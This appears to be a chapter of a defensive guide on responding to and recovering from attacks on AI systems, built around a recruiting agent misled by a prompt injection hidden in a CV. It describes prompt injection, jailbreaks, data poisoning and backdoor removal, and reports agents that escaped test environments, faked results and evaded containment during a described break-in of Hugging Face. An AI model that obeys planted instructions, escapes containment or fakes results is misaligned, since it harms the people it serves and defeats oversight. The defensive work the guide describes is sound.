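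The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, writes its playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for response steps and the conditions that link them. Security software can run such a playbook once the firm has added the details of its own systems. The firm should first test it on a copy of the recruiting tool, because a false alarm could start the whole sequence. It makes sense to automate steps that are easy to reverse, such as disabling the email function, and to let a person decide whether to replace credentials or delete data.

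### Identifying and scoring AI flaws

If the cause is a flaw in someone else's product, other users need a way to refer to it, usually a CVE number, which identifies one publicly known flaw in a particular product. A separate system, CVSS, scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

The CVE system works well for the ordinary software in an AI system. Willison points out that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Anyone who runs Artifactory can look up the affected versions and install the update. The CVE system can also handle some prompt injections. CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions leak a company's internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers.

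A weakness in the model itself is harder to register. It's unclear whether a jailbreak that works on five companies' models is one flaw or five, or whether it counts as fixed once further training cuts its success rate from 20% to 2%. CVSS has no field for a success rate, and the damage depends on what the deployer connects to the model. The same injection might produce a silly answer in a chatbot but make the recruiting tool send an email. OWASP's AIVSS project is developing scores that account for an agent's autonomy and tools, but the firm shouldn't expect its suppliers to use them yet.

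Until there is a common standard, a useful report of a flaw would include the model and its version, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, the number that succeeded, and the harm in that particular product. Incident records differ from these reports because an incident may involve several flaws, or none that anyone can patch. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

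### Who has to be told, and when?

Several laws may require the firm or its suppliers to report an incident. Most apply because of the kind of organisation or data involved, whether or not AI was the cause.

| Law | Who reports | Main deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach | May 2018 |
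| US securities rules | listed companies | four business days after deciding that an incident is material | December 2023 |
| EU NIS2 directive | important organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | October 2024, through national laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | makers of the most capable general-purpose models | without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
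| EU Cyber Resilience Act | makers of products with digital elements | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | with the high-risk rules, from December 2027 for recruitment |

The recruiting firm is most likely to face the GDPR deadline, for example if the agent emailed applicants' details to a stranger. It would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. One analyst working eight-hour days can review only 480 of the 1,600 suspect actions in that time, but the law lets the firm send what it knows and add details later.

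The laws aimed at AI developers cover fewer incidents than their names suggest. Under the California law, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Article 55 of the AI Act is broader, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for the models it covers sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

Hugging Face published its first account three days after the last action it reconstructed. The delay was much longer for an Australian Medicare portal, where the government learned only in September of access from June. By then, a system that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no record of it. Australia's data breach law, in force since February 2018, generally allows an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If the breach is likely to cause serious harm, the organisation must then notify the regulator and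 the people affected as soon as practicable.

A fast notice will be incomplete. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it didn't know which model had attacked it or whether the attack had affected customers' data, and advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. By 27 July, it could report that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the evaluation. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes later corrections by both companies and argues that changing an account of an incident is not a failure as long as the correction is open and dated.

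Reporting a crime is a separate decision. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", and reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asked why the United States wasn't charging OpenAI under the country's main computer crime law.

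## How is a compromised AI system repaired?

After containment and investigation, the recruiting firm knows that a hidden instruction in a CV misled its hiring agent. But the agent is still out of service, its memory may contain notes from the attacker, and some candidates have false scores. The remaining work depends mainly on which parts of the system the attack changed.

### From restoring data to retraining

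Megas and colleagues rank repairs by difficulty in the row on carrying out recovery plans (RC.RP-01). In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data from a backup, updates software or replaces credentials. In harder cases, it rolls back to an older version of the system, and in the hardest, it retrains the model completely. The table applies this order to the main attacks.

| What the attack left behind | Repair | Who can make it |
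|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | replace them, and any key that can create more | deployer |
| A poisoned document or memory note | remove it or restore a clean backup, then rebuild the index | deployer |
| A changed prompt, tool or setting | roll back to the last clean version | deployer |
| An altered model file | load a fresh copy with a valid signature | whoever runs the model |
| A backdoor from fine-tuning | return to the base model and fine-tune again on clean data | whoever fine-tuned it |
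| A backdoor from the original training | use an older model or retrain | provider |

Jailbreaks and prompt injections don't fit this order well. Unless the attacker left something behind, there is nothing to restore, and an older version of the system probably has the same weakness. The firm has to harden the system instead. Theft of weights has no real repair, because changes the provider makes to its own copy don't affect the stolen one.

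A rollback works only if the firm has saved a version of the system from before the compromise. It should save the model version, prompts, tools and settings together, since a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. The older version will lack any security fixes made since, so the firm has to apply those again before putting it back into service.

If the fault is in a hosted model, the firm can't retrain it. It can ask for an earlier version, if the provider still offers one, and send the provider the evidence needed to reproduce the problem. While the firm waits, it can remove the email function or have recruiters read the CVs. Zeltser and Yu also list choosing another provider as a form of recovery. Switching makes sense for a backdoor, which another company's model is unlikely to share, but less so for prompt injection, since attacks that work on a strong model often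 work on others too.

### Cleaning retrieval stores and memory

Besides the original documents, a retrieval store usually holds passages split from them and a vector for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An index finds the vectors closest to a query. If the firm deletes a poisoned file but not its vectors, the agent may keep retrieving the text. If it deletes only the vectors, the next update from the document folder may put them back.

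The investigators' trace shows which documents the agent read before it misbehaved. The firm should then look for related entries, such as files from the same account, files uploaded around the same time, and passages with similar wording. Testing each suspect document in a copy of the system can show whether it changes the agent's behaviour, but this can miss an instruction that an attacker has split across several documents that look harmless separately.

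Deleting individual entries is enough if the attacker could only add documents. An attacker who could write to the index itself may also have changed vectors or access permissions, so the firm should rebuild the whole index from clean originals.

Agent memory is harder to clean because the agent may have paraphrased the attacker's text. Suppose the agent has written 400 notes since it read the hostile CV. If each note records the session and sources it came from, the firm can find the notes based on that CV, and then any later notes based on those. Without such records, the safest choice is to discard all 400, including the useful ones.

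The firm also has to choose a backup from before the first poisoned entry. If an entry stayed in the store for 45 days and the firm keeps backups for 30, every backup contains it. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the backup since the firm made it, so it can't rule out poisoning. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues recommend testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning before using them. The firm can do the same for a retrieval store by loading the backup into an isolated copy of the tool and repeating the queries that led to the attack. It then has to screen each document that arrived after the backup and add back the legitimate ones.

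### Undoing the agent's actions

Repairing the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. For each action, the firm needs to know what the agent changed and what was there before.

| Action | Remedy | Record needed | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a candidate's score | restore the old score | the old score | decisions based on the false score |
| Deleted a file | restore the file | a backup or earlier version | loss of recent changes |
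| Invited the wrong person | send a correction | the recipient and the message | the recipient's wasted time, or a complaint |
| Sent personal data to a stranger | ask for deletion, notify the people affected | the recipient and the data | the stranger's copy |

Restoring old values without checking the current ones can cause new errors. Suppose the agent changed a score from 6 to 9, and a recruiter later corrected it to 7. Restoring the 6 would erase the recruiter's correction. A safer program works backwards from the latest change. It restores the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

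An ordinary trace may not contain enough information to undo an agent's changes. It can record that the agent called a function to set a score to 9, but not that the score had been 6. The function should therefore save the old value whenever it writes a new one. Many databases already keep a log of changes, and version control software keeps earlier versions of files.

Rollback tools for AI agents tend to record an agent's changes to files more fully than its effects elsewhere. Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. These saved files before the agent changed them with its editing tools, but did not track files changed by commands the agent ran. Restoring a checkpoint also couldn't recall an email the agent had sent or reverse a change it had made to an outside database.

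Before anything goes wrong, the firm can make some actions easier to undo. For example, the email tool could hold each invitation for an hour before sending it, and the database could hide deleted records for a month before erasing them. These delays help only if the firm notices the attack in time.

### Exact unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. The most reliable method, called exact unlearning, is to retrain the model without those examples. The recruiting firm may be able to afford this, since it can discard its fine-tuned weights, return to the public base model and fine-tune again on clean CVs. Retraining from scratch could be extremely expensive for the provider of a large model.

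*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA, a form of exact unlearning that requires less computation than retraining on all the data. The developer splits the training data into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each, sharing no information between models during training. The system responds to a query by combining the models' predictions in a vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards of equal size, this takes about a twentieth of the work.

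SISA also divides each shard into slices. The developer trains on the first slice, saves the model, adds the second slice, saves it again, and so on. Retraining can then start from the last version saved before the unwanted example appeared.

Deleting one applicant's CV is much easier than removing a poisoning attack. Suppose an attacker has spread 250 poisoned documents at random across 20 shards. That number was enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments on poisoning described earlier. The chance that a particular shard contains none of them is

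$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{20}\right)^{250} \approx 0.0000027.$$

The chance that any of the 20 shards is clean is about 1 in 18,500, so the developer will almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Even with ten slices per shard, about 14 of the 20 models will have a poisoned document in their first slice and will have to start from the beginning. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous deletions from several shards as a limitation of SISA.

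Using more shards would leave more of them clean. With 1,000, only about 221 would contain poison. But each model would learn from just 0.1% of the data, and every query would go through 1,000 models. This might be tolerable for a small classifier that scores CVs, but is hard to imagine for a large language model.

However, the same random spread might weaken the attack. Each of the 20 models would see only 12 or 13 poisoned documents, and the attack in the earlier experiments failed with 100, so an attacker might need thousands of documents to plant the backdoor in most of the models. This inference comes from experiments on ordinary models, so a developer would need to test it before relying on it.

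Grouping the data by source could reduce the retraining needed for a repair. If all the poison came from one supplier and that supplier's data were in one shard, the developer would need to retrain only one model. However, each model would learn from less varied examples, and poison concentrated in one shard would be more likely to work on the model trained on it.

Even full retraining works only if the developer can find the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can bring the trigger back in the new model. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found half, the remaining 250 could be enough to recreate the backdoor.

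### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead of retraining the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

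None of the methods removed every type of poison. One attack lowered the image classifier's general accuracy to about 82%, and further training on clean data raised it to 88%, close to the 89% achieved by retraining. But this usually failed against targeted poison, which causes errors on particular inputs. Another method, gradient ascent, reduced the effect of targeted poison on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. When used against the attack on general accuracy, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

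Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples seem to move the weights further than ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also seem to move the weights in directions where clean examples barely move them, so more clean training would improve the model's performance on ordinary tasks without removing the poison's effect. The supporting experiments used much simpler models, so this explanation may not hold for large language models.

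Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, got much better results by using examples that contained the trigger. They worked with CLIP, a family of models that connects images and text. Their method first trains the compromised model on more triggered examples, which strengthens the backdoor. It then measures how this training changed the weights and moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

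$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_b - \alpha(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b).$$

Here $\theta_b$ are the compromised model's weights, $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. The researchers chose $\alpha$ by trying different values on a small test set. On three image datasets, with 2,000 triggered examples, the method cut the attack's success rate by about 98% or more and kept about 96% of the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

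This is good evidence that some backdoors are separate enough from a model's other abilities to remove. It also fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' suggestion that an effective repair has to use the poisoned examples. Those figures are for a defender who knows the trigger, but the researchers still reported successful repairs, with more than 90% of clean accuracy kept, when they had to reconstruct an unknown trigger. However, CLIP models are very different from an agent whose backdoor might involve a long sequence of tool calls.

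More recent work on language models has found that a repair can replace one bad behaviour with another. Suppose a trigger phrase makes the recruiting tool choose "interview" with 98% probability, leaving 1% each for "reject" and "hold". Gradient ascent trains the model to make "interview" less likely when the phrase is present. The lost probability goes to the other two answers, but that part of the training doesn't ensure that it goes to the correct one, so the phrase could now make the tool reject good candidates.

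Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, try to remove backdoors by training the model on pairs of inputs that are identical except for the trigger. Their method penalises differences between the model's two answers and between its internal representations of the two inputs. It also includes ordinary training on clean data and a penalty for moving too far from the original weights.

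The researchers tested five models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on three text-classification datasets and three attacks. For each combination, they inserted the trigger into every test input and compared the repaired model's accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data. Their method came closer to the retrained model's accuracy than the best alternative did in 30 of the 45 combinations.

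One of the largest improvements was on Llama 2, where the new method left an accuracy gap of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the alternative. But the alternative's gap varied widely across its three runs, so the size of this improvement is uncertain. The new method's worst result was on Mistral, where it left a gap of 31.7 points. The method also depends on finding enough poisoned examples to estimate the trigger, and Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how errors at that step affect the repair.

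Approximate unlearning is therefore worth trying when retraining is too expensive and the developer knows the trigger, but it isn't reliable enough for the model to return to service without extensive testing. The recruiting firm has less reason to use unlearning because it can fine-tune the base model again.

### Quick patches for jailbreaks

A provider that finds a new jailbreak can update a filter without changing the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the provider has seen only a few successful attacks. The tests used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each protected by an input filter.

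In the best method, another language model imitated the observed jailbreaks, writing 1,000 attempts per strategy for different harmful requests. The researchers trained the filter on these and on harmless queries, then adjusted its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. With one observed example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants, such as the same requests in a different code, by 93.6%. Writing more examples helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

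Filters that match character patterns also worked well on attacks similar to the observed ones, but much less well on the variants. Hurried fixes often have this problem, because a developer can easily block the exact wording in a bug report and leave the underlying method working.

A persistent attacker can still succeed after a 93.6% reduction in a jailbreak's success rate. If the jailbreak originally worked on half of attempts, its variants would work on about 3.2%, and someone making 100 independent attempts would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new filter and adapt. Patching after an attack is more useful when harm builds up over many attempts than when one successful answer could cause a disaster.

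Providers have adopted similar methods. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described using newly discovered jailbreaks to generate synthetic ones, then training a new classifier on the synthetic jailbreaks. In December 2025, OpenAI described a related process for the agent in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker searches for new prompt injections, and OpenAI uses the successful ones to train an updated model and improve the surrounding safeguards.

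Firms that deploy hosted models can receive these fixes without installing anything, but an unannounced change may affect their own work. A firm that runs a downloaded model has to find and install each fix itself.

### Checking that a repair worked

To test a repair, the firm should repeat the original attack many times, but a pass may only mean that the system now detects that particular attack. Different wording might still exploit the same flaw, or the trigger might now cause a different error.

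Suppose the tool once gave candidates three extra points for mentioning a certain sailing club. After the repair, the firm finds that none of those candidates receives an undeserved interview. This result would look the same if the tool now deducted points for mentioning the club. A better test scores each CV twice, with and without the club's name, and checks for any difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, 400 pairs give a 95% margin of error of

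$$1.96 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{400}} \approx 0.1 \text{ points}.$$

An average difference of −0.4 points would therefore be clear evidence of a new bias, even though the original attack no longer works. The firm should also look at individual pairs, because large increases and decreases can cancel out in an average.

Some standard checks for unlearning can also be misleading. A membership inference test estimates whether an example was in the training data, often by checking whether the model's error on it is unusually small. Most of the unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on such a test, but a more sensitive one showed that the poison still affected the models. *Position* (2026) argues that poisoning is therefore a useful test of unlearning. Poisoned examples are meant to change a model's behaviour, so the developer has to check whether that behaviour has gone,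 not only whether the model has stopped repeating the examples.

The best way to check a repair is to compare the repaired model with a clean one, either retrained without the poisoned data or saved before the compromise. The developer can give both models the same inputs, with and without the trigger, and look for differences. If no clean model exists, the developer can still compare the repaired model's answers with correct ones, but it will be harder to tell a remaining effect of the poisoning from an ordinary mistake.

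The firm also needs to check that the repair hasn't made the tool worse at its normal work. Detecting a small drop takes a large test. If the tool completes about 90% of ordinary tasks and the firm tests the old and new versions on separate sets of tasks, each set needs about 770 tasks to estimate the difference to within three percentage points. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. The test should include harmless CVs that resemble the attack, such as one from a security specialist who describes prompt injection, because an overcautious repair is most likely to fail on those.

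| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original attack | the repair failed outright |
| Try new wordings and strategies | the repair blocks only the known example |
| Compare inputs with and without the trigger | the trigger now causes a different error |
| Run ordinary tasks and harmless lookalikes | the repair made the tool less useful |
| Search memory, backups and accounts | the attacker left another way back in |

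The testers who try new wordings and strategies should know what the firm changed, since real attackers may learn it too. Even then, the tests can't cover a second trigger that nobody has discovered. Megas and colleagues recommend checking restored models and data for leftover poison before confirming that a system is back to normal, but only under Defend. In the matching cell under Secure, they write that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so a firm could check only that the server is running and miss the backdoor.

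The recruiting firm can reduce the remaining risk by restoring the tool in stages. At first, the tool could score CVs while recruiters make their own decisions without seeing its scores. If the scores agree with the recruiters' decisions about as often as before the attack, the firm could let recruiters use the scores again. It could restore the email function last, with a recruiter approving each invitation. The firm could also add the attack and its variants to the regression tests.

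## Which stages have the fewest defences?

The recruiting firm can test its tool with any of several free programs, but if someone has poisoned the model, the only dependable repair is to retrain it on clean data. This contrast suggests that defences become scarcer towards the end of the lifecycle. One can check this by comparing a list of what was missing in 2020 with what has appeared since, or by counting how much AI-specific advice the main frameworks offer for each stage. Both checks point to recovery as the stage with the fewest defences. The evidence that response lacks defences is weaker than it first appears.

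### What organisations lacked in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each, they spoke to a developer who built machine-learning models and to the person responsible for security, who was sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations considered AI security important to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst was still mainly worried about "spearphishing and malware on the box".

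The paper gives two figures for its main result, the share of organisations that lack the right tools to secure their AI systems. The figure is 25 of 28 in the introduction, but 22 of 25 in the findings and the accompanying table, which leave out three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction probably counts those three as lacking tools, which would bring 22 up to 25. The difference hardly matters, since the two figures come to 89% and 88%. Even if all three had every tool they needed, 79% of the 28 organisations would still lack the right tools.

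The wording is a bigger problem, because the table covers whether an organisation secures its machine-learning systems today, while the text covers whether it has the right tools. An organisation could answer yes to the first question and still lack the right tools.

The sample was also small and unusual. It included ten cybersecurity companies and no startups, and most of the organisations were headquartered in the United States or Europe. Even in a random sample, a result of 22 out of 25 would be consistent with a true share of about 69% to 97%. Two of the paper's tables, on types of organisation and on the most damaging attacks, each add up to 29 instead of 28, so a difference of one or two answers is not meaningful.

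In the second of those tables, each organisation could choose only one attack, the one that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. None chose attacks on the supply chain or on software dependencies, although attackers have since distributed malware in model files on Hugging Face. These choices reflect what people feared in 2020 and are a poor guide to where their defences were missing.

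### The twelve gaps in 2026

The more lasting part of the paper is its list of gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle, a process Microsoft developed after the Code Red worm of 2001 to catch flaws before software reaches customers. They listed 12 established practices in ordinary software that had no good equivalent in machine learning. Five concerned building a system, three deploying it, and four responding to an attack.

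The table below marks a gap as "filled" if the requested work now exists in a form other organisations can use, "partly" if an important piece is still missing, and "open" if the gap's main question has no dependable answer. The second column shows which of the five stages of defence each gap belongs to.

| Gap in 2020 | Stage | In 2026 | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared catalogue of attacks | testing | filled | ATLAS describes and numbers attack techniques |
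| Secure coding guidance | hardening | partly | researchers have published safe designs for agents, but NIST has no draft controls for them |
| Static and dynamic analysis | testing | partly | tools can attack a running model or scan its file for code, but can't rule out a backdoor |
| Logging | hardening | partly | OpenTelemetry has common fields, but most are provisional and the most useful are off by default |
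| Monitoring, with rules that analysts can share | detection | partly | many filters exist, but a rule about one agent's behaviour seldom suits another |
| Automatic tests before release | testing | filled | open tools can rerun attacks whenever the system changes |
| Red teaming | testing | filled | providers run automated attackers, and public contests attract hundreds of people |
| Transparency centres | testing | partly | outsiders have inspected one laboratory's records, after an incident |
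| Tracking and scoring of flaws | response | partly | CVE numbers cover flaws in products, but weaknesses in models have no standard score |
| Incident response playbooks | response | filled | CoSAI publishes playbooks that software can run |
| Forensics | response | partly | investigators have reconstructed a major break-in, but tools for explaining a model's actions are mostly research software |
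| Repairing or patching models | recovery | open | cheap repairs often leave poison behind, and prompt injection has no complete patch |

Of the twelve gaps, four are filled, seven are partly filled and one is open. Three of the four filled gaps concern testing, and the only gap that concerns recovery is the open one.

Red teaming has changed the most. Kumar and colleagues described it as unexplored outside Facebook, which had just started the first industrial AI red team. Logging has improved less than one might expect from the number of available fields. Kumar and colleagues recommended running the most harmful attacks against one's own system and checking that each could be traced in the telemetry. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the recruiting tool would fail that check, because the record of an email would omit the recipient.

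Some of these grades are arguable. A transparency centre is a secure facility where visitors can examine a product's source code and test its security. The nearest recent equivalent is the visit to OpenAI's offices by investigators working with METR, who read the agents' records but couldn't run the main model. A stricter grader would call the transparency-centre gap open, and might downgrade playbooks to "partly" because Kumar and colleagues also wanted a way to work out how far an incident had spread. A playbook alone can't do that, as OpenAI's nine-day search for versions of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. With both changes, three gaps would still count as filled, all in testing.

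The paper's questions about forensics were which evidence to collect, how to collect it when another company runs the model, and how to identify the attacker. Investigators have made good progress on deciding which evidence to collect. When another company runs the model, what they can collect still depends on what that company is willing to share. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker until it and OpenAI compared their findings.

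The questions about repair are still the most relevant. In 2016, Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after users poisoned it. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that a company can't always suspend a model, for example when it runs on customers' own devices. They asked how to patch such a model, and how to confirm that the patched version worked as well as the old one and no longer had the same weakness. Quick filter updates for new jailbreaks don't solve either problem, because they don't change the model.

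However, one entry isn't enough to show that recovery has the fewest defences. The list is also older than today's agents, so it doesn't cover prompt injection, agents' credentials or poisoned memory. The frameworks cover all three, and their tables have enough entries to make a count meaningful.

### Counting the frameworks

In the Secure column of NIST's draft, Megas and colleagues write "standard cybersecurity practices apply" in 57 of the 106 rows, meaning that they consider an organisation's existing activities sufficient. Some of those rows still contain AI-specific advice in the general column, so the table also shows how many rows have no AI-specific advice in either column. The last two columns cover Secure only, and count the rows with the highest priority and the rows that refer to at least one ATLAS mitigation.

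| Function | Rows | Standard practice under Secure | The same, with no general advice | Highest priority | Refers to an ATLAS mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 18 (58%) | 11 (35%) | 6 | 9 |
| Identify | 21 | 10 (48%) | 7 (33%) | 6 | 0 |
| Protect | 22 | 9 (41%) | 4 (18%) | 7 | 14 |
| Detect | 11 | 6 (55%) | 6 (55%) | 2 | 6 |
| Respond | 13 | 8 (62%) | 8 (62%) | 2 | 0 |
| Recover | 8 | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) | 0 | 1 |

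By the first count, Recover has the largest share of blanks and Respond comes second, but the differences are small. Govern is four percentage points behind Respond. Detect would overtake it if the count included the row on monitoring outside providers, where Megas and colleagues find no AI-specific considerations but word the point differently. Recover has so few rows that filling one blank would lower its share by more than 12 points.

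The general column makes the contrast much sharper because it has advice for five of Protect's nine blank rows, such as patching AI libraries and giving agents identities that others can verify, but for none of the 14 blank rows in Respond and Recover. Neither column has advice on AI for about a fifth of the Protect rows, compared with two-thirds of the Respond and Recover rows taken together.

The priorities follow a similar pattern, although they measure urgency, not how many defences exist. Both high-priority rows in Respond concern investigation. On finding the root cause, Megas and colleagues expect that complex attacks may require new expertise, tools and methods. On preserving incident data, they recommend recording when the model was trained, which dataset version it used and its hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training). The recruiting firm could record all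 of this for its fine-tuned model, but only the provider could do so for a hosted one.

The references in the ATLAS column are only examples, and a zero may just mean that the catalogue deals with other matters. Identify has no references, even though testing is the stage with the most mature tools. The six rows in Detect all refer to the same entry, on telemetry logging, so they represent one measure. Respond's zero is consistent with the view that response has few defences, but is only weak evidence for it.

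Zeltser and Yu mark three of the 48 cells in the AI Defense Matrix as "generic", and all three fall under Respond or Recover. The three cells cover incident response for containers, restoring the platform that runs models, and switching to a backup network. Three labels placed at random would all land in those two columns only about 3% of the time, so the pattern is probably not an accident.

The pattern is modest, though, because the other 13 cells in those columns contain measures that are not marked generic, such as disabling a plugin, quarantining a dataset and re-indexing a database. The label is also somewhat inconsistent. The only measure listed for protecting training data is data access control, which is not marked generic even though most firms already use it for other data, such as payroll records.

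### Where the products are

Zeltser and Yu also name the kinds of tool that "anchor" the matrix row for each class of asset. These tools give a rough picture of what vendors sell.

| Asset class | Main kinds of tool | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-workload platforms | security posture management, which looks for unsafe settings | Identify |
| AI orchestration tools | application security, bills of materials, prompt defence | Identify, Protect |
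| AI-generated code | static analysis that recognises AI's typical mistakes | Protect |
| AI gateways and routers | gateways that inspect traffic and restrict tools | Protect |
| AI model | model security, governance tools | Govern, Protect |
| Training data | provenance, poisoning detection, access control | Identify, Protect, Detect |
| Runtime AI data | prompt defence, access control, guardrails | Protect, Detect |
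| AI agent identities | management of non-human identities | Protect, with some response |

The third column is an interpretation, since many products do several jobs. An identity tool that issues an agent's credentials can often revoke them too, and a gateway can block traffic during an incident. Still, none of the eight rows is mainly about a tool for responding to attacks or recovering from them. OpenAI also wanted a testing tool when it announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo.

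The Respond stage may have more defences than the small number of products suggests. Many entries under Respond are actions staff can take with software they already have, such as ending a session, revoking a credential or reverting a change to code. The firm can switch off its hiring agent's email function without buying anything, if an engineer has already built the switch. By contrast, nobody can screen a million prompts a day by hand, so a market for filters was almost bound to appear.

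A count of defences could also wrongly include products that use AI for security work but do not protect AI systems. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues suggest that AI could choose which systems to restore first or draft updates for stakeholders. Six of the eight Recover rows contain a suggestion of this kind, so counting them would make recovery look well supplied. But an AI system that schedules the repair of a payroll server does not remove a backdoor from the recruiting firm's model. Similarly, the number of AI agents that vendors sell to security teams does not measure how well anyone can protect an agent.

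### Is a blank cell a gap?

A coverage gap is a combination of asset and stage that has no adequate defence. A blank cell is evidence of a gap only if ordinary practice is inadequate there, and ordinary practice is often adequate. For example, one of the blank rows in Recover concerns sharing public updates through approved channels, and a company probably doesn't need a special procedure for that just because an incident involved a language model. Much of Hugging Face's response in July 2026, such as replacing stolen credentials, was also ordinary practice.

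Containment is a more doubtful case. Megas and colleagues give it a priority of 2 under Secure because incidents started by AI can move faster than people, but they consider the methods unchanged. OpenAI's experience at the start of that month is evidence against this, because its agents were back on the public internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming, despite standard containment measures. Ordinary malware doesn't look for a new way out when an administrator closes the old one, although a human intruder might.

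The draft contains better advice than its Secure column suggests. Besides the containment steps for agents mentioned earlier, Megas and colleagues use the Defend column to list what to remove after an attack, including poisoned training data, vulnerable AI libraries and access by hostile tools. In the row on estimating an incident's size, they suggest assessing the damage to the model's integrity, how much training data was exposed and how long the model was unavailable. They also recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a rollback. This advice would be useful for the hiring agent too.

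A recount that includes the Defend column gives a very different result.

| Function | Rows | Standard practice under both Secure and Defend |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 (19%) |
| Identify | 21 | 4 (19%) |
| Protect | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Detect | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Respond | 13 | 1 (8%) |
| Recover | 8 | 2 (25%) |

Respond and Recover together are blank in 3 of 21 rows, and Identify and Protect in 6 of 43, or 14% in both cases. Some of the Defend advice doesn't carry over to other AI systems. For example, the Defend advice in the row on escalating incidents covers what to do when an AI tool misclassifies an incident. But most of the advice in the 11 affected Respond and Recover rows would apply to any AI system, so the apparent shortage of guidance on response is mainly a result of which column the guidance was put in.

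Some advice on response and recovery also appears under other functions. The row on incident response plans is under Identify. Its Secure cell includes reducing the model's access to data, tools and networks, using logs to find the problem, and restoring earlier versions of the model and perhaps of the dataset. Under Protect, a row on resilience contains a warning that restoring an older model may not help, because it may share the new one's weakness. A count by function doesn't include either row under Respond or Recover.

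Recovery may also seem to have few defences because general security frameworks devote little space to it. Of the 106 outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, which is not specific to AI, only 8 belong to Recover and 13 to Respond, compared with 22 for Protect and 31 for Govern. Any profile based on the framework will have the same imbalance. Using percentages rather than the total number of measures per stage corrects for this.

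The two frameworks are also not fully independent of each other, because both use NIST's functions and rely on expert judgement about what counts as specific to AI. If specialists in general have paid more attention to prevention, that could have influenced both frameworks.

A filled cell can be misleading too. In the matrix's row for runtime data, Zeltser and Yu include agent memory under Govern, Protect and Detect. Under Respond they list ending the session and isolating the source of retrieved documents, and under Recover they list restoring and re-indexing the vector database. Restoring the database may remove an attacker's entries from the agent's memory if the memory is stored there, but neither cell covers memory kept in ordinary files. The row for models has a similar omission. Its Protect cell includes safeguarding the weights, but its Respond and Recover cells are about rolling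 back, restoring or replacing the model, which does nothing about a stolen copy.

The cells with the most entries aren't necessarily the safest, either. Protect has the smallest share of blanks in the Secure column and the most products, yet adaptive attacks have defeated most of the published prompt-injection defences they were tested on, and some popular filters miss the majority of attacks on agents. Hardening a model against hostile text would rank much lower if these tables counted only defences that work reliably. Limits on what the agent can do are more reliable, but they make up only a few entries.

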